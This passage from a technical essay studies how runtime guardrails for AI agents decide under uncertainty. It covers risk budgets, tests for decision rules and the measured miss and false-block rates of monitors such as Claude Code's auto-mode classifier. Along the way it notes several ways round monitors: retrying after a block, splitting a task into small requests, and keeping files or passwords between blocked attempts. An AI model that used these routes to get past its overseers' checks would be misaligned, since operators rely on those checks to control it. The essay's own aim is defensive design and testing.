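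Minimax regret usually does better, as Che and colleagues found for signals of unknown quality, but it can also ignore the data. Manski cites a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye, in which the choice of treatment can depend on a characteristic that varies continuously between patients, such as exact blood pressure. Minimax regret ignores the data in this case if the effect of treatment may differ by any amount between patients who are almost alike. A guardrail would be in the same position if every request were slightly different and its models put no limit on how much the harm could vary between similar requests. To learn from past requests, it needs models in which similar requests carry similar risks.

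### Alpha-maxmin in a sailing simulator

Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, tested a planner that uses alpha-maxmin at every step. The planner steers a simulated boat with a broken rudder across a 40-by-40 grid with damaging reefs along its edges. The wind in each cell has a 10% chance of shifting by 45 degrees, so the boat almost never meets the same situation twice. The planner can draw only 500 samples from the simulator, so many models of what each move will do remain plausible.

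Across 500 trials with random starting points and goals, planners that gave moderate weight to both the worst and the best case could earn about 10% more than a standard planner that ignores ambiguity. Planners that considered only the worst case could do much worse than the standard planner, and those that considered only the best case took needless gambles.

Full pessimism didn't add much safety either. The fully pessimistic version almost completely avoided the reefs, but so did the standard planner. Another worst-case planner from earlier work, which builds its set of models differently, often got stuck on the reefs. Beard and colleagues suspect that its confidence intervals provide very little information when almost every situation is new. Since this planner and the fully pessimistic version both rely on the worst case, the difference must come from the models or the search, not the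 attitude to ambiguity.

These results are weak support for an intermediate α in a guardrail. The best value was chosen after seeing the results, but a designer would have to choose it beforehand. Optimism also helps partly because it sends the boat into unfamiliar water, where it can find goals beyond its planning horizon. Such exploration is useful for a robot when a few mistakes are acceptable, but a guardrail exists partly to prevent it.

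### Minimax regret as a way to train

The largest trial of minimax regret used it to train agents, not to approve single actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. In one task, a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in most training mazes, so always going to that corner earns almost as much reward as looking for the cheese. After training, the mouse faces mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

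Averaging can miss this mistake. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum reward. Real training stops short of the best possible average, and if it stops within 1% of it, the mouse may never stop going to the corner.

Minimax regret focuses on the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, which are the mazes where it ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the maximum regret within some margin of its smallest possible value, the agent's average reward on any mix of the mazes is within that same margin of the best achievable.

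The experiments used three maze tasks and varied the share of revealing mazes (those that separate the two goals) from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The averaging method trained on mazes drawn at random. The regret methods stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those, and the more advanced versions also edited stored mazes to produce similar ones.

In two of the tasks, averaging learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes were revealing. In the third, 1% was enough. In the corner task, all the regret methods learned the right goal when 1% of mazes were revealing, and some did so with fewer. The best method combined editing with an exact calculation of the highest possible reward, and it kept working at every tested share above zero. Longer training didn't bring averaging level with the regret methods. In one task with very few revealing mazes, it still did worse after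 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret methods did after 200 million.

#### Where regret training failed

Most of the regret methods failed when revealing mazes became rare enough, because they could keep only mazes they had already sampled. Editing that could turn ordinary mazes into revealing ones removed this limit, and training then produced the right goal even when the original mix contained no revealing mazes.

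A more serious problem is that regret depends on the best achievable reward, which is often unknown. The practical methods estimated it as the highest reward the agent had earned in that maze. In the most complex task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the agent rarely did well by luck in a revealing maze, so the estimated regret was too low and the editing method did worse than plain averaging. A guardrail that uses minimax regret has the same weakness if nobody has worked out how good the best alternative would be.

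Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents with maxmin in two of the tasks, so their study is one of the few that compare rules directly. Maxmin failed badly because it selects the mazes where the mouse earns least, and the mouse earns nothing when walls cut off the cheese. In the corner task, about 80% of the stored mazes were impossible under most training mixes, compared with 18% of the ordinary mazes. The agents learned so little that they did poorly even in ordinary mazes. An unavoidable loss distorted maxmin in the same way in the server-update example, but did not affect minimax regret.

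The result doesn't carry over directly to a guardrail deciding about a single action. The mouse can see the maze, so one policy can be right in every maze and the largest regret can fall to zero. A guardrail has to decide without knowing which world model is true, so some regret is unavoidable. The method also assumes that training gives the correct reward in the rare mazes. Regret looks more promising as a way to choose training cases for a learned guardrail, by searching for requests where its verdict is much worse than the best one, though somebody would still have to know the correct verdicts.

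Rigter and colleagues compared their approximate minimax-regret planning method with maxmin and with planning for the average model. The tasks included steering an underwater glider through currents taken from real forecasts. Their method did considerably better, but they judged every plan by its maximum regret, which their method is designed to minimise.

### What people do when a hedge disappears

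In the reversals described earlier, a maxmin guardrail plans to quarantine the data but then restores the configuration. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, gave 157 people in Rotterdam a version of Ellsberg's urn that sets up the same conflict.

A bag held 200 cards, half odd-numbered and half even-numbered. In each half, 33 cards were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow. The split between blue and yellow was unknown but the same in both halves. People chose one colour to bet on for odd cards and one for even cards, with a prize of €10. Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones gives exactly 67 winning cards, whatever the split, while betting on red for both gives 66.

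The experimenters then announced whether the drawn card was odd or even and let people choose again. The announcement removes the hedge, because if the card is odd, blue could have anywhere from 1 to 67 winning cards out of 100, while red has exactly 33.

Separate questions identified 51 people as averse to ambiguity. Of these, 47% broke dynamic consistency by changing their choice after the announcement, and 26% broke consequentialism by choosing differently than they had in a similar bet with no history. Among the 66 ambiguity-neutral people, 21% broke each principle. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse people who had chosen the hedge. After the announcement, 17 switched to red and only four kept to their plan.

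Another 19 ambiguity-averse people kept both principles, which should be impossible for someone who always takes the better of two known odds. All but one did so by betting on red from the start, giving up one winning card. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that these people took a short cut, because the hedge is harder to spot and missing it costs only about 5 cents on average. Excluding them, only 17.6% of the ambiguity-averse group kept to their plans. In an earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, which asked people to imagine the announcement, the figure was 14.5%.

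The experiment had tiny stakes and only one announcement. People didn't know they would choose again, so the experiment can't show whether they would have planned around their later choices.

These findings don't show which principle a guardrail should give up, because a common habit isn't necessarily a good one. But they matter when a guardrail refers cases to people. An administrator who approved a plan to quarantine the data may well prefer to restore the configuration if asked again after the test, so a human reviewer can bring back the reversal that the designer removed from the guardrail. If the company wants the original plan carried out, it should show the reviewer that plan and ask whether anything unexpected has happened, instead of presenting the choice as a new one.

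## Setting limits for a whole deployment and testing the rule before use

A harm threshold limits the risk of one action, but an operator usually cares whether anything goes badly wrong over a month or a year. In the exploding bandit of Bengio and colleagues, 25 pulls at a 10% risk each would carry a 93% risk of at least one explosion. To keep the total risk from 1,000 actions under 1%, an operator must hold the average to about 0.001% per action, or one in 100,000.

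The total risk is at most the sum of the individual risks, however the actions are connected. If the actions are independent, the total is slightly lower than the sum, but the difference hardly matters with risks this small (0.995% instead of 1%).

A limit on the average rate of harm does not cap the total harm over a deployment. *CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phone apps, lets users require that on average at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. An agent that meets this requirement could still take ten harmful actions in every thousand. The formula behind the guarantee also includes blocked actions in the total, so if the guardrail blocks half of all proposed actions, up to 2% of those it allows could be harmful.

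No fixed risk limit per action is low enough for an agent that runs indefinitely. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) shows that if some minimum risk remains at every safety-critical opportunity, the chance of at least one violation approaches 100%. If the risk is 0.1% per opportunity, that chance reaches 95% after about 3,000 opportunities. The operator therefore needs a risk budget for each period, such as a year, or a limit per action that keeps shrinking.

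### Sharing out a total

In their 2026 paper from LawZero, Bengio and colleagues limit how much each answer may raise the log-odds of harm. They set a separate limit for the whole deployment, compared with a system that withholds every answer. Meeting the first limit doesn't guarantee meeting the second, even if the guardrail has an exact posterior. Suppose harm has a background probability of 0.1% and the limit per answer is 0.5. If the increases add up, ten answers just under the limit could raise the probability to almost 13%. The paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that makes its users more vulnerable over many turns, each of which the guardrail accepts.

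For a deployment of fixed length, the paper suggests dividing the total limit among answers, either by giving each the same limit or by keeping a running budget. It leaves open when a budget should reset.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that splitting the error budget equally across steps maximises the guaranteed chance of completing them all without an error, provided that each step's limit holds whenever all the earlier steps went well. But the advantage is tiny. Splitting 4% equally over four steps guarantees a 96.06% chance of success, compared with 96% if one step gets the whole budget. A designer can therefore give more of the budget to the steps where caution has the greatest downside.

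A running risk budget adapts as the task proceeds. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the guardrail compares the estimated risk of each step with the remaining budget. If the risk is lower, it allows the step. If the risk is higher, it looks for another action. If the two are equal, it allows the step and then stops the task. The operator should still cap the risk of single actions, because an agent can meet a budget on average and still take some unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

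The budget also has to cover all the agents that share a risk. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents working for a company with a $250,000 limit on its exposure to loss. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert prompted all of them to buy at once. Every purchase passed its individual check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

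A shared budget kept all 300 runs within the limit. It charged each order for a high estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery. It let through all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those in the rush. Stopping all purchases once losses reached the limit worked less well, because news of the losses could arrive too late. The budget's weak point is that its charges can be too low if many losses have the same cause.

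With any running budget, the guardrail's decisions depend on how much of the budget earlier actions have used. The guardrail might allow a deletion in the morning and block the same deletion in the afternoon, so an auditor needs the record of earlier use to check either decision.

### Choosing the overall figure

The size of the total is a judgement about acceptable loss, which none of the four rules can supply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum standard for AI companies, along with a shared way of measuring whether a model meets it. For misuse, such as cyberattacks, they measure risk as expected harm per year:

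expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They compare the result with a figure from California's AI safety law, SB-53, which treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. By their central estimates, keeping the expected cyber harm from the most capable models below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. These estimates rest on illustrative assumptions, and the law's figure applies to a single incident, not a year. For biological weapons, they conclude that there isn't yet enough evidence to set a numerical threshold.

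A company can use the same arithmetic for its guardrail. Suppose it accepts an expected loss of $10,000 a year from wrongful deletions, and each one costs $1 million. That allows an average of 0.01 wrongful deletions a year. If the agent makes 1,000 deletions a year, the probability that any one of them is wrongful can be at most one in 100,000. The company would have to halve that limit if the agent made twice as many deletions.

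Expected harm counts many small losses the same as one disaster with an equal total loss. Common crimes such as phishing account for about 73% of Anterola and colleagues' estimate of cyber harm. A company mainly worried about disasters should set a separate budget for disasters.

### Adding up risk when models disagree

Suppose an agent updates two servers, one after the other. Updating one of them has a 5% chance of destroying its data because of a fault, but two credible models disagree about which server has the fault.

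| | First server | Second server | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Model B | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst model at each step | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |

If the fault stays on one server, the total risk is 5% under either model. Choosing the worst model separately at each step gives 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, which assumes that the fault can move with the agent from one server to the next. That is the right calculation if an attacker can watch the first update and then tamper with the second server. With 20 servers and 20 models that each place the fault on a different server, the total risk is 5% by the first calculation and 64% by the second.

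A running budget can lead to the same mistake. If the company allows a total risk of 6% and the guardrail adds the worst estimate at each step, it will refuse the second update. For a fixed fault, the guardrail should instead keep a separate running total for each model and block an action only if it would push some credible model's total over the limit. Both totals would be 5% after the two updates, so the guardrail would allow both updates. It should also keep the totals for models that leave the credible set, since later evidence may bring them back.

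Even if the risk budget is tracked correctly, the total risk can reach the budget plus δ, the chance that the true model ever drops out of the credible set. With a budget of 1% and a δ of 5%, the total could be as high as 6%. If the true model has a prior of 0.01, reducing δ to 0.1% requires a κ below one in 100,000.

When harm requires several failures in a row, multiplying their average rates can underestimate the risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one hidden factor decides whether every attempt succeeds. If the factor is present 5% of the time, two safeguards that both depend on it fail together 5% of the time, not the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their average failure rates. The product is a safe upper limit only if each safeguard's failure rate stays at or below 5% whatever has happened before, including when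 the other safeguard has just failed.

### How much a clean test record proves

A limit of one failure in 100,000 trials is hard to confirm by testing, because 95% confidence requires about 300,000 independent trials with no failures. Actions within the same task aren't independent, so *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which actions an agent may take directly, sets its threshold using only one record from each task. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead measures the risk of complete tasks, which is closer to what an operator cares about. Testers should still check individual steps, because one severe step can produce the same total risk as several moderate ones.

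The same test record can also support very different conclusions about a deployment, depending on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start an agent ten times at each stage, and it fails every time. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same conclusion for only ten attempts.

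An agent that can save files or passwords between blocked requests is closer to the second case. Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than from the testers' prepared starting points. The tests don't check this assumption.

### Tests for the decision rule

The designer can find some faults in a rule without causing real harm by collecting a few dozen reference cases, including some with known answers, and checking whether the rule's verdicts change when they shouldn't.

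| Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Move κ, α or θ slightly above and below the chosen value | A verdict flips within the range the designer considers reasonable, or jumps between Block and Allow without passing through a restricted option |
| Split one model into two near-copies | The verdict changes although the evidence hasn't |
| Add an option, then take it away | The choice between the original options changes |
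| Divide one task into many small requests | The guardrail approves all the pieces of a task that it refuses as a whole |
| Shuffle evidence whose order carries no information | The verdict depends on the order |
| Record the plan, then supply each expected result | The guardrail abandons the plan although nothing unexpected has happened |

The server update fails the first test under smooth ambiguity with θ = 0.01, because lowering θ to 0.008 changes the verdict from the staged release to Allow. The designer could gather more evidence about M3 or send such cases to a human. Choosing θ to get the preferred answer would defeat the purpose of the test.

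The test with extra options matters most for minimax regret, because the benchmark depends on which options are available. The test should include options the agent might propose, not just obviously bad ones.

The exact posterior doesn't depend on the order of independent observations. If shuffling them changes a verdict, the fault lies in the rule, in how it updates its models, or in the trained network that approximates the posterior. The designer can narrow this down by repeating the test on a problem small enough to calculate the posterior exactly.

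A reversed plan isn't always a fault, because the designer may have chosen a rule that depends only on outcomes that are still possible. In that case, the guardrail should predict its own reversal, and the test should check whether the prediction was right.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Designers should measure both how many harmful actions a guardrail lets through and how many harmless ones it blocks, because a guardrail that blocks everything lets no harmful actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both figures for a guardrail in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. That guardrail is a trained classifier, not a set of world models, but designers can test either kind in the same way.

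The guardrail in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. A first filter alone missed 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions, and has since made this guardrail the default on most individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

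Needless blocks also add up over a deployment. If each action has a 0.4% chance of being needlessly blocked, independently of the others, a task with 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one needless block.

Knowing why a guardrail makes mistakes is as useful as knowing how many it makes. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses 307 false alarms and 268 missed dangers from a guardrail that checks each step. About 44% of the false alarms involved harmless uses of sensitive tools. Test cases should therefore include routine uses of these tools, such as deleting a temporary file, as well as attacks.

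Blocking can also cause harm. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares 300 runs of a coding agent with and without a guardrail. Reviewers judged that the guardrail made 129 runs safer but introduced unsafe behaviour in seven. In 55 runs, the agent left some harmless work unfinished. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) adds that a block may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needed.

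### When the guardrail rejects everything

The designer should also force the guardrail to reject every action at different points in a task and check the state of the system afterward. Stopping before a database migration begins may be harmless, but stopping halfway through could leave customers unable to log in. The fallback fails the test if it leaves the system in a worse state than one of the rejected actions would have. The designer should run the same test for a task that stops because it has used up its risk budget.

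In Claude Code, a blocked agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system asks a human, or ends the process if no human is available. Allowing retries keeps a false alarm from ruining a long task, but it also gives a determined agent several chances. If each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time.

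The human reviewer needs testing too. According to Anthropic, users approve 93% of permission requests, and many stop paying close attention. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that the reviews are poor. Adding a few requests that the reviewer should refuse would show whether referring decisions to a human gives any protection.

### What no test can show

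A guardrail may pass many tests and still make mistakes that no better design could eliminate. Amer and colleagues study guards that inspect a language model's output before anyone uses it. If the model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide which outputs are forbidden.

For many rules about what a program does, no algorithm can judge every program correctly. Suppose a company forbids programs that delete customer data. A program could run a calculation and delete the data only if the calculation finishes. A perfect guard could then determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do. Every guard for such a rule misjudges infinitely many programs, and any guard that blocks all the forbidden ones also blocks infinitely many permitted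 ones.

A perfect guard exists in principle if outputs have a maximum length, although finding or running it may be impractical. A monitor can also perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. This is a good reason to check an agent's commands as it issues them rather than rely on reading its script beforehand.

Perfectly enforcing a list of forbidden actions doesn't prevent all harm. A monitor can stop every deletion, but the command doesn't show whether another program still needs the records. The guardrail still has to estimate that from its world models, all of which may be wrong even if it passes the tests.

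The theorem also doesn't show that mistakes are common. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard catches every forbidden output while rarely blocking a permitted one. But an attacker can look for the rare cases where a guard fails. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes a loss of $1 million, the expected loss is at least $500 per request, even if the guard's average error rate is tiny.

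Amer and colleagues therefore recommend stating a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and kind of attacker that rate covers, and who reviews the mistakes. For the database agent, the company might accept at most a 1% chance per year of a wrongful deletion, for up to 1,000 deletions requested by its own staff, with a named administrator reviewing every block and loss. If the agent starts taking requests from customers, that figure no longer applies and the company has to repeat the tests.
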